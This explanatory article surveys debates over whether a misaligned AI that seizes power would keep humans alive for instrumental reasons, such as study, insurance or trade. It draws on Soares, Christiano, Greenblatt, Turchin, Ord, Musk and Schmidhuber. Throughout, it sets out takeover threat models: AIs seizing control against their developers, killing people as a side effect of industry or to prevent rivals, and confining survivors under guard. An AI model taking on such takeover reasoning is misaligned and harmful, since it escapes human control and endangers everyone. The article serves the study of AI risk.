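# Instrumental reasons a takeover AI might keep humans alive

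## Why an indifferent AI might kill people, and what could count against it

In an AI takeover, an artificial intelligence (AI), or a group of AIs acting together, seizes effectively all power from humans against its developers' intentions. Researchers disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. Many of those who worry about takeover expect everyone to die, even if the AI hates no one. A smaller body of writing asks whether the AI might keep some people alive because they are useful to it. For example, it might study them, learn from them how civilisations arise, hold them in reserve in case it makes mistakes, or use its treatment of them to show other powerful agents that it can behave well.

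An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals other than the ones its developers meant it to have. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves some other goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It does not value steel or electricity for their own sake, but it has an instrumental reason to acquire both because they help it make paperclips. It is also indifferent to people, meaning that it gives human life no value in itself, positive or negative. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a short version of the example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of AI takeover. In that version, the paperclip maximiser does not hate you, but it could turn your atoms into paperclips, so leaving you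 alone would mean fewer paperclips.

Few people expect a real AI to care about paperclips. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the 2025 online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead imagines a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that cares about perhaps ten million strange things. Keeping humans happy, free and alive is not the best way to fulfil any of them. The paperclip example still works because agents with very different final goals share many instrumental reasons. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal.

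### The default argument for death

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) concluded from this that indifference alone could be enough to cause extinction. Soares (2023) gives the fullest short statement of the reasoning in a forum post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, which explains in three parts why an AI that did not care about people would bother to destroy them.

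People and the living things around them contain matter and energy that an AI could use. Soares argues that the AI would have reason to take them even though it could mine the Sun or the asteroids, which hold far more than the Earth, because it can take both the Sun and the biosphere. In Soares's view, all that matters is whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the sum, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That early energy would let the AI expand sooner and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach.

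The AI's industry could also kill people without using their bodies for anything. If the AI encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches its light, the Earth freezes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied at length under Soares's post, thought it more likely and more important that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate long before anyone enclosed the Sun. Soares said more generally on the Clearer Thinking podcast that people "tend to die as a side effect" when an uncaring AI uses the world's resources for its own ends. This part of the argument assumes the least about the AI, because it requires only that the AI make too little effort to avoid killing people, not that it plan to kill them.

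An AI might also kill people because they are a danger to it. They might try to shut it down, and having built one superintelligence, they could build another. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement treats a rival as the more pressing worry, since it could destroy the first AI or force it to divide the universe. The AI does not control when people might build a rival, so it might have to act early, even while it is still young and vulnerable. Several AIs sharing power would reason the same way about newcomers. Soares adds that killing people looks easier than watching all of them forever while they try to evade surveillance.

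These three parts do not support the conclusion equally. The argument from danger gives the AI a reason to take away people's power, which it might manage without killing them. The supplement lists an alternative to ending humanity's ability to build rivals, in which the AI becomes so strong that no later superintelligence could even inconvenience it, though the supplement describes this as doubtful. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, argues that an AI that sets out to kill everyone provokes the resistance it fears, and would do better to make itself indestructible first, after which it has little reason to kill. Christiano likewise thought the motive to kill was strongest in weak AIs, and that for a very powerful AI both the danger from people and the value of their atoms would be negligible.

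Christiano still put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50%. He expected most of that risk to come from conflict. A settled society of AIs would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but an AI at war with its peers could lose a large share of everything by waiting. A weak AI might also kill people while seizing power, for instance by carrying out threats. And some AIs might want something specific that leaves no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. He ranked resource-gathering by an indifferent AI below all of these risks.

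AI Impacts, a research group, has pointed out that an AI which killed everybody in a society like today's would probably destroy itself too, because it would need people to keep the power stations running. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement therefore expects a cautious AI to build its own supply chains before it acts openly, at first by hiring people who each do one small task and know nothing of the others. People are useful as labour only until the AI can run its own factories, so a reason to keep them alive after a takeover has to be something other than their labour.

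### Indifference is not uselessness

An AI that doesn't value human life for its own sake can still have a reason to preserve it, just as an engineer may keep a spare pump for years without caring about the pump itself. The default argument leaves out this possibility. When Soares compares the energy in the biosphere with what it would take to extract it, he counts people only as fuel and assumes that the AI gains nothing from keeping them alive.

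Soares had said that his post covered only AIs that were truly indifferent. Another participant in the discussion under the post replied that this excludes AIs that happen to care slightly about people, but does not address people's instrumental value for trade and science, or the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond if it killed people. These omissions matter because part of the post answers people who say that sparing humanity would take few of the AI's resources. If it would, a weak instrumental reason might be enough for the AI to spare them.

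Soares conceded that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, and he did not rule out with high confidence that humanity would end up with a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he found such outcomes relatively implausible and thought they mattered little compared with the loss of nearly everything else humanity might have had. He also thought that most people who ask why the AI would kill them have simpler hopes, such as that it will leave them alone, trade with them or care about them. The exchange therefore left the instrumental reasons mostly unexamined.

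### The test an instrumental reason has to pass

People could be useful to an AI and still not be worth keeping alive. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates this with an attempt to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if you have an Oreo to sell and Arnault would get more than $77 of value from it, he has no reason to pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

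The same thing happened to horses. Sotala and Yampolskiy, drawing on Clark, report that Britain's horse population peaked in 1901, when 3.25 million of them ploughed fields, pulled wagons and carried soldiers. By 1924 there were fewer than two million. Horses could still do this work, but once engines did the same jobs, the wage at which horses could have stayed in work no longer covered their feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy use the case to argue against the idea that AIs would spare people in order to trade with them, since a powerful AI could remove its human trading partners and make better ones.

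An indifferent AI has reason to keep people alive only if their benefit over the best substitute outweighs the resources it gives up to preserve them plus the risk they still pose under guard. A substitute is anything that could give the AI the same kind of benefit, such as written records, simulations, newly designed minds, or brain scans detailed enough, in principle, to run or rebuild the person. The resources given up are measured as a share of what the AI would eventually have, and include losses from any delay to its projects and whatever it spends on guarding people.

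A small improvement in a substitute for living people could remove an AI's reason to keep them alive for study, even if their value far exceeds the resources and risk involved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that living people are worth 100 units to an AI as objects of study, that keeping them takes resources worth 3, and that the remaining risk amounts to 1. If brain scans would supply 95 of the 100 units, living people add 5, which is more than the combined 4, so the AI keeps them. If better scans would supply 97, living people add only 3, and the AI has no reason to keep them.

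Turchin proposed a similar sum without that term. He adds up what an AI would gain by preserving humanity: pleasing the owners of a simulation it might be in, making other practical use of people, and honouring bargains with agents it can predict but never contact. He then subtracts the value of permanently ending the risk from humans and of taking their atoms and habitat. If the result stays above zero at every moment, people survive. One of the practical uses he lists is the unique information each person holds, but he notes that the AI could store this with few resources by uploading people (copying their minds into a computer) and bring them back later if it needed them. The AI could therefore value the information highly and still let every living person die.

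None of these reasons depends on the AI being kind. Soares points out that the economy now has little need of horses, and that those still alive are there because some humans like having them around. An AI that liked having people around would value them for their own sake, and so would not be indifferent. Whether AIs might come to care slightly about people is a separate dispute, and most of Christiano's case for survival depends on it. Usefulness and caring are easy to confuse when the AI's reason for keeping people is to learn from them. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, argues that a superintelligence would probably learn about the world and test hypotheses without feeling fascination, much as a chess program wins without a drive to win. If so, the AI might study people for as long as the results were useful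 to its other goals and would have no wish to continue after that.

People whom an AI keeps alive would not necessarily have good lives. A laboratory has a strong reason to keep its mice alive but much less reason to give them the conditions they would prefer. The comparison can also depend on the number of people, since the first thousand might supply nearly everything the AI wants from humanity and the next billion almost nothing.

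### How the idea developed

Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. The modern discussion took shape around 2007. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reported that September from a San Francisco conference of some 600 people. The alternative to keeping humans as pets was an AI that turned the whole Earth into computing material. In the same year Rolf Nelson proposed a way to deter a hostile AI, which Turchin later summarised. Nelson publicly promised that if humanity built a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humans, so that a real hostile AI could never be sure it was not one of the simulations. A blog on the scheme, whose last post that year was *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), listed ways it could fail, beginning with an AI that destroys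 the world before it has thought about simulations. The blogger thought the scheme had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing given the stakes.

In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was working on the survey with Yampolskiy, asked readers of the web forum LessWrong for arguments that AIs would need humans. He had two sources, one of them Butler. He wanted reasons to think that killing people would destroy something essentially irreplaceable, rather than the argument from trade, for which he already had citations. One reader suggested that AIs would study their own origins to work out what aliens might be like. Another cited an interview in which the novelist Vernor Vinge said that people could serve as a kind of backup, since they would build machines again if all the existing ones failed.

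Turchin collected many of these ideas in a text written in 2017 and revised in 2021. He addressed it to the AI itself, reasoning that any AI interested in improving itself will read what humans have written about AI. The text gives around 40 arguments for sparing humanity. Most resemble Pascal's wager: each has a small chance of being right but a very large benefit if it is. The practical uses he suggests for people range from simulating the human past to sorting garbage, though he concedes that nanotechnology would sort garbage more efficiently.

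The argument between Soares and Christiano followed in 2023, Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight came out in 2024, and the book and its supplement came out in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that whatever an AI might want from people, it can probably get something better elsewhere. Christiano's main point was that an AI would give up so little by keeping people alive that very slight reasons could decide the matter.

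## What keeping people alive would cost, and how strong a motive it takes

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most human societies would willingly spend far more than that on goals as minor as treating fictional characters well.

What an AI would gain by killing people is also what it gives up by sparing them: its preservation cost.

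The share of its resources an AI would need to keep people alive depends on how much it preserves. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks three options in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Leaving the Earth fit to live on would take the most, though he thinks it would probably still be less than a billionth. Letting industry boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people live in shelters would take less. Scanning people's brains and keeping the people only as uploads would take the least, which might be about a trillionth.

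### Why delay is the main cost

An AI that wants to use as much of the universe as it can reach loses very little by leaving people some matter and energy. It loses more by setting out late, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and distant galaxies eventually recede beyond the reach of anything sent from here, even light. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) calls the region still within reach the affectable universe, a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years that contains about 20 billion galaxies.

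The radius shrinks by about one light year every year, or one part in 16.5 billion. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost each year is about three times that, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion and puts the loss at about three galaxies a year. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. The table shows the same calculation for other delays.

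| Delay | Share of the affectable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | less than a hundredth of one |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion | about a quarter of one |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | about 3 |
| 3 years | 1 part in 1.7 billion | about 9 |
| 1 million years | 1 part in 5,000 | 3 to 4 million |

These shares are about the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light, because slower spacecraft can reach fewer galaxies to begin with. The shares depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that the analysis will need redoing if the expansion of the universe turns out not to be accelerating.

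On these figures, Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to a delay of two days to five years. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He would expect hours or days if AI progress were extremely fast, which he finds implausible. In the discussion under his post, Greenblatt put the delay from sparing the Earth at less than three years and probably less than one. Moving everyone into shelters would probably take less than a month. All of these delays are shorter than five years, so they come to less than a billionth.

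The difference between sparing the Earth and sheltering people comes from where the AI gets its first materials. An AI that spares the Earth must do more of its early building in space, perhaps starting with the Moon and then Mercury. If it only has to keep people alive, Greenblatt suggests, it can build at full speed on the Earth until it has enough industry to make shelters, then pause just long enough to get people inside before the environment becomes deadly.

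Greenblatt's figure for uploads is harder to reconcile with the delay calculation. If uploading everyone takes only a trillionth of the AI's resources, gathering and scanning the whole human population must delay the AI by less than two days. But he said in the discussion that scanning people would cause a delay comparable to sheltering them. If he is right, keeping people alive would take only slightly more resources than scanning them, and an AI would need only a slight reason to prefer it.

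Once people are safely housed, keeping them alive takes almost none of the AI's resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving humanity an entire star would use far less than 10⁻²⁰ of those resources in the long term, provided the AI is patient and doesn't especially want resources close to the Earth. Ord's count of the stars within reach, between 10²¹ and 10²³, supports this. By that count, a month's delay loses the AI at least ten billion times as much as giving up the star does.

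### Matter, energy and guards

An AI that has not yet left the Solar System has far less to spare. Turchin estimated how many tonnes of material it would need to house people there. The International Space Station, which he takes to weigh 300 tonnes, supports six people, or one for every 50 tonnes. He assumes that an AI could build more efficiently and manage with 10 tonnes each, or 100 billion tonnes for 10 billion people. The Earth's mass is 6×10²¹ tonnes, 60 billion times as much. Turchin also estimates that the Earth makes up about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner Solar System, so housing everyone would take less than one part in 100 billion of that matter.

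The figure of one part in 60 billion also appears in the delay calculation, but only by coincidence. Turchin's figure is a share of one planet, and Ord's is a share of 20 billion galaxies. Ten tonnes per person may be too little to live on for long. But at the space station's 50 tonnes per person, the habitats would still use only one part in 12 billion of the Earth.

The same calculation explains why Turchin regards preserving the whole planet as the option requiring the most resources. An AI in a hurry to enclose the Sun would want the Earth's mass, though he adds that the planet's gravity may make it harder to mine than asteroids. A small group of people would need only a space base of a few thousand tonnes.

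Supplying people with energy would be an even smaller burden. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 10 billion people use about a trillion watts. The Sun puts out about 4×10²⁶ watts, which is 400 trillion times as much. Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight covers a more generous arrangement, in which the AI leaves a hole in its shell of solar collectors so that daylight still reaches the Earth. The AI would give up 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2 billion. The $77 in his Oreo example is the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion. The full burden would be somewhat larger, because the AI would also have to steer orbiting collectors around the gap.

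People also need watching, and Soares thought killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on his post replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person. These would be extra copies of machines the AI already had everywhere else, and they could also staff the human habitat. They could restrain any dangerous physical act and put controls in every computer and robot that people used. Running them would not take much energy compared with what people's own bodies use. Even if each person's police used a thousand times as much power as the person, together they would use only one part in 400 billion of the Sun's output.

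Another participant was not convinced that this would be safe. Over an extremely long confinement, some mathematical genius might work out in their head how to build a superintelligence and find a place to run it where the guards weren't looking. This new rival might be more than a nuisance even to an AI with a trillion times its computing power. The participant noted that even a small threat would give the AI a reason to kill everyone if it set the AI back more than the killing would.

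This objection is stronger than it looks, because keeping people alive would otherwise take so little from the AI. If the AI could lose everything in an escape, a one in 60 billion chance of an escape is as bad for it as a month's delay. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Serious trouble is much less bad than losing everything, particularly for an AI that has already spread to other stars. Even so, the AI's expected loss from the remaining risk could be larger than what it spends on guards, and nobody has estimated that risk carefully.

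### A small share can still be a high price

A quarter of a galaxy is a negligible share of 20 billion galaxies, but it contains about 25 billion stars if a typical galaxy has 100 billion. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI would give up resources to keep people alive is about whether the AI would care more about the share it gives up or the absolute amount.

One participant in the discussion under Greenblatt's post argued that caring slightly about something doesn't lead to giving it a small share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't devote 1% of the pantry to apples, but buys only peaches. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about people could find a better use for every galaxy, including the one it would lose by sparing the Earth. Another participant made the point with computation, estimating that the matter needed to keep one person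 comfortable could do as much computing in a second as all existing computers could do in about 3 billion years. This estimate assumed a computing density that the participant considered a plausible lower bound on what is achievable.

Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on people, however large those resources turn out to be. Humans often behave like this. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to spare people.

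An indifferent AI has no such concern for people, so it would have to judge them by what they contribute to its other goals. This makes the question simpler in one way, because what the AI loses by keeping people alive and what it gains are now in the same units. If it values every galaxy equally and keeping people alive delays it by a month, they have to be worth a quarter of a galaxy to it in expectation, and more if they still pose any risk under guard.

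Ord argues that a civilisation should accept a year's delay if the year improved its spacecraft's speed, its chance of surviving until launch or the quality of what it did in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion. *The precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future, argues more generally that the relative loss is what matters. By the same reasoning, an AI should be willing to wait a year for living people if they could improve its later decisions by one part in 5 billion more than the best substitute could, which may not be hard to achieve. A motive that weak is enough only if the AI is patient, secure and careful about tiny gains.

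### When small costs become decisive

The delay calculation assumes that the AI values a month now no more than any later month. An impatient AI would value it more. If an AI discounted the future by 1% a year, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of the future's value, some 50 million times the loss from galaxies it could no longer reach. Greenblatt notes that such an AI is also less likely to take over, because it has less to gain from a distant future and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

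Rivalry between AIs could have a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AIs of equal size are racing to build industry and each doubles every month. If one pauses for a month to put people in shelters, it ends up half the size of the other. If the larger AI then takes everything, the smaller one loses its whole future because it paused. This is why Christiano expected conflict to cause most of the deaths. The danger goes away if the AIs can agree to share the delay, and Greenblatt counts only races in which they fail to coordinate.

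Turchin estimates that for a weak AI still fighting for control, being switched off would be a billion times worse than going without people's atoms. Any plan that raised its chance of winning by more than one in 60 billion would be worth more to it than a month's head start. A slight motive to spare people therefore gives them almost no protection if killing them would help the AI win.

It is less clear that killing people would help an AI take over. One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that releasing an engineered virus, once there were enough robots to replace human labour, would make every later step of a takeover simpler to plan. Greenblatt replied that coups kill surprisingly few people, and that an AI steadily gaining power could provoke a stronger response by killing many people early.

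An AI might also have a sufficient motive to keep people alive and never act on it. People and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that take few resources but are largely unrelated to their other work, because noticing them and organising the work takes effort. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would neglect people in this way, and adds that an AI running a huge industrial expansion may be better than a human organisation at handling small matters. A motive tied to one of the AI's main projects, such as a research programme that needs living people, would be harder to overlook.

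### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt combined these considerations into an overall estimate. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also counts uploading or altering people in ways they would not accept on reflection as death, and he defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

He thinks there is an 85% chance that a takeover AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, because of impatience, a race or neglect. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then allows for a 30% chance that the motive is a large one, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which lowers the chance that it is not enough from 20% to 15%. This raises the product to 72% and leaves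 a 28% chance that nothing protects people from the AI's industry. He lowers that to 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An active wish to kill people or remake them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

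The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%, or combine to 22.5% if treated as independent. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people killed to about 51%, close to his stated 50%. The 35% is also roughly consistent with his other figures, which imply that outside the extinction cases, industry kills about 16% of people and the takeover about 21%, for a combined toll of about a third.

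The arithmetic is sound, but the estimates behind it are not very stable. In the later discussion, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than one part in 10 billion on them, but in another reply he put the chance of sufficient kindness at roughly 50%. He also gave a 75% chance that trade with other agents would supply the motive, provided that the AI cares about such trade and nobody outbids the agents who want people alive. If the 35% and the 75% were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated, so the true figure is lower. By then he had also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%.

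One reply to Greenblatt puts expected deaths given takeover much higher, at around 89%, because it treats partial survival as unlikely. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and the AI would then have a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths jump. The reply compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. It also argues that a rogue AI probably wouldn't measure its losses in galaxies at all, because AIs that defy people today tend to be behaving erratically when they do.

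The argument about resistance is strongest if the AI starts ruining the planet while people can still fight back. It is weaker once the AI has effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes when he estimates what the shelters would require. The 89% also depends on what counts as a takeover. The reply gives superintelligence a 29% chance of killing everyone or nearly everyone, an 8% chance of killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of killing fewer than 1%. These figures yield 89% if only the first two outcomes count as takeovers and half of people die in the second, since 29 plus half of 8 is 33, and 33 divided by 37 is 0.89. Under that definition, an AI that seized power but killed almost nobody would not have carried out a takeover. The 29% also includes cases in which a tiny fraction of humanity lives on in something like a zoo, which is one way people might be useful to an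 AI.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the outline of the argument but not the 85% chance that the AI would have a motive to spare people. The commenter gave a 1% chance that an AI would care about people because of its training and another 1% that it would bargain with humans in other branches of reality who had managed to build a safe AI. The commenter gave motives involving aliens 5 to 10%, because the aliens would have to care specifically that humans went on existing. If the total is about 10%, the first step of Greenblatt's calculation gives people an 8% chance of being protected from the AI's industry, instead of Greenblatt's 68%. The whole difference comes from how likely the AI is to have a motive, since the commenter did not dispute how few resources it would take to spare people.

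Both estimates count only two motives, caring about people for their own sake and being rewarded by someone else for sparing them. They leave out an AI that keeps people to study them or as insurance against its own mistakes. If Greenblatt is right about the rest, these omitted motives can't change much. Even if every AI had one, the 85% would become 100%, and the chance of protection would rise from 68% to 80%. On the commenter's figures, it would rise from 8% to 80%. The omitted motives therefore matter most to someone who doubts that an AI would care about people or be rewarded for sparing them.

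## People as objects of scientific study

An AI that doesn't care about people might still want to learn from them. Writers often conflate two claims behind this idea. One is that a powerful AI would be curious and want knowledge for its own sake. The other is that any AI has an instrumental reason to gather information, because better information leads to better decisions.

An AI that studied people out of curiosity and one that wanted information only for its decisions could both be indifferent to them, since each would value only what it learned. But the curious AI might keep studying people long after the results stopped being useful for its other goals, while the other AI would stop.

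*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, argues that the second kind of AI is much more likely. Animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge often turns out to be useful in unforeseeable ways. An AI could get the same benefit by estimating how useful information is likely to be. It could even make discoveries that seem to require idle curiosity, such as finding treasure buried under an odd patch of dirt. If it noticed that odd patches sometimes hide valuable things, it could adopt a policy of checking them whenever doing so takes little effort. By the same reasoning, an AI with no curiosity might study people before it knew how the results would be useful.

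### What information is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information (VOI) by comparing how well an agent can expect to do with the information and without it:

VOI = Eₒ[ maxₐ E(U | a, o) ] − maxₐ E(U | a)

Here *a* is the action the agent chooses, *o* is what it observes if it investigates, and *U* is how well things turn out by its own standards. *E* is an average weighted by probability. The part after the minus sign is the result the agent expects if it picks the best action now. The part before it is the result the agent expects if it waits for the observation and then picks the best action, averaged over all possible observations. If no observation could change the agent's choice, the two parts are equal and the information is worth nothing, even if it is interesting.

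Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is about to settle thousands of star systems with copies of itself and has to decide how to govern them. Central control is worth 100 units to it. Letting the colonies govern themselves, roughly as human states do, is worth 120 if whatever keeps human societies cooperative would also work among AIs, but only 60 if human cooperation depends on quirks of human biology. The AI thinks these possibilities are equally likely, so self-government is worth 90 on average and the AI would choose central control. If studying people would show which possibility is true, the AI would get 120 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 110, so the study is worth 10 units.

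Even a much weaker reason could be enough. If the AI gave human arrangements only a one in a million chance of working among AIs, finding out whether they would work would be worth about one part in 5 million of its future. That is a thousand times what it would lose by setting out for other galaxies a year later. The comparison assumes that the AI would need living people to find out.

The value of studying people falls as the AI learns more. Suppose each study gives the right answer 90% of the time, and errors are independent across studies. If the first study favours self-government, the AI chooses that and expects 114 units. Otherwise it keeps central control and gets 100, so the average is 107.

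| Studies completed | Expected result | Gain from the latest study | Most that further study could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 107 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 107.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 109.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 109.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The third study adds slightly more than the second, because it can break a tie between the first two, but the most that further study could add keeps falling. If each study used up 1 unit of resources and the AI had to choose the number of studies in advance, it would do best with three. After those, it would have no reason to keep anyone alive to study this question.

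An AI would have more than one question about people, and new ones might come up for a long time. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes an extreme case, an AI that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and can't work out the best recipe without testing different ones. It might use one of its billion galaxies to test recipes for a million years. Once the improvements became negligible, it would use all the other galaxies to make the best recipe and never experiment again. An AI that studied people in this way might keep them for a very long time, but it would have no reason to keep them forever.

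### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk made the claim about curiosity famous in July 2023, when he presented his new company, xAI. He wanted to build a "maximally curious" AI that sought the truth, and he thought such an AI would favour humanity. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with a built-in morality might flip to the opposite morality.

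On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Musk drew the same conclusion from xAI's mission to understand the universe. He argued that only something that exists and is curious can understand the universe, and that a curious AI would want humanity to continue so it could see where humanity was heading. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain very few extra robots, all of them identical, and would lose the information associated with humanity and any chance to see how people might evolve.

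This answer improves on the comparison with rocks because it accounts for how little the AI would give up. It also doesn't depend on people staying in charge. Musk said he didn't think humans would control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to assume they could if there were a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence. Patel suggested that this made Musk a doomer whose best hope was that AI would keep people around because they were interesting. Musk replied that he was trying to be realistic. He called his predictions about Grok, xAI's model, "only probabilities", and said that trying to give it the right mission was better than not trying.

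He also said he would tell Grok to care about expanding human consciousness. An AI that cared about that would value people for their own sake rather than out of curiosity.

Musk repeated the argument in an interview with Walter Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and broadcast in October. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (Kuai Keji), in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said that an AI curious about life and the universe might prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to several planets. He also compared humanity's future position to that of chimpanzees, which can't give humans orders but which humans mostly leave alone. In 虎嗅网 (Huxiu)'s version, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), the chimpanzees live in a nature reserve, where humans watch them from a distance and don't try to rule them.

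### Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity

Musk does not define in these arguments what makes one thing more interesting than another. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already offered a definition. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he proposed rewarding a curious agent whenever it gets better at compressing its data.

To compress data is to describe it in fewer bits. Someone who films falling apples can store every frame separately, or can notice that all the apples speed up in the same way and store little more than where each one started. Newton's law of gravity shortens the description of every falling object at once. In the theory, an agent keeps a complete record *h* of what it has observed, and a program that compresses the record. *C* is the number of bits the program needs. When the agent learns a better program, it receives

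reward = C(old program, h) − C(new program, h)

The agent tests both programs on the same record, so the reward measures what it has learned and not a change in the data. It gets nothing for data that it already compresses as well as possible or can't learn to compress. In Schmidhuber's theory, an agent sitting in the dark gets bored because it can soon predict everything it will see, and an agent watching white noise on a screen gets bored because it can predict almost nothing and can't learn to do better. His earliest curious systems, in 1990, earned their reward for prediction errors. He changed this the following year because such an agent would seek out noise.

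Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI's record of a village takes up 1 million bits. The AI learns the villagers' language and can now describe the record in 700,000 bits, which earns it a reward of 300,000. Working out who is related to whom shortens the description to 600,000 bits and earns another 100,000. If no program could describe the record in fewer than 550,000 bits, the AI can earn at most 50,000 more, however long it studies. The total reward from any fixed record is therefore limited.

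Living villagers keep adding to the record, so they can be a source of reward for longer than a fixed archive can. But new observations provide reward only if they contain patterns the AI has not yet learned. The reward stops once the AI can predict the villagers as well as anything could, even if the record keeps growing.

Schmidhuber's 2017 essay for Scientific American, *Falling Walls*, predicted that life would continue to fascinate some AIs, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". His theory explains this limit, because an AI that fully understands something has no compression progress left to make on it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that AIs would at first want to understand life completely, along with their own origins in human civilisation. They would then lose interest, as anyone does in things they understand, and other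 AIs would become their most interesting sources of information.

The theory gives people less protection than the remark suggests. An agent also gets bored with something it does not understand if it could make faster progress elsewhere. An AI might therefore stop studying people before it understood them, because physics or other AIs offered more reward for the same effort. Schmidhuber expects something like this, since the same sentence of the essay predicts that most AIs will be more interested in the opportunities for robots in space. The Hindu's headline for its interview with him that December, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), is more reassuring than his theory.

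His paper also gives a reason to doubt that very capable AIs would be curious in this sense. He recommends building curiosity into an agent because it saves computation when other rewards are rare, but an ideal problem solver with unlimited computing power would work out for itself whether curiosity was useful and act accordingly. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* similarly suggests that an AI that starts out with a drive to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation.

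### How a curious AI could go wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days of the talk, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI that found people interesting might give half of them good lives and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep them all in tanks. Schmidhuber's formula doesn't penalize this, because the reward depends only on what the AI learns.

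Alexander also expected the interest to wear off. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. After studying human flourishing for a thousand years, an AI might likewise decide that intelligent lizard-people would be more interesting and replace humans with them. It might also never find the same things interesting about humans that humans do. If the most complex thing about humans were how their fingerprints form, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and take no interest in human culture.

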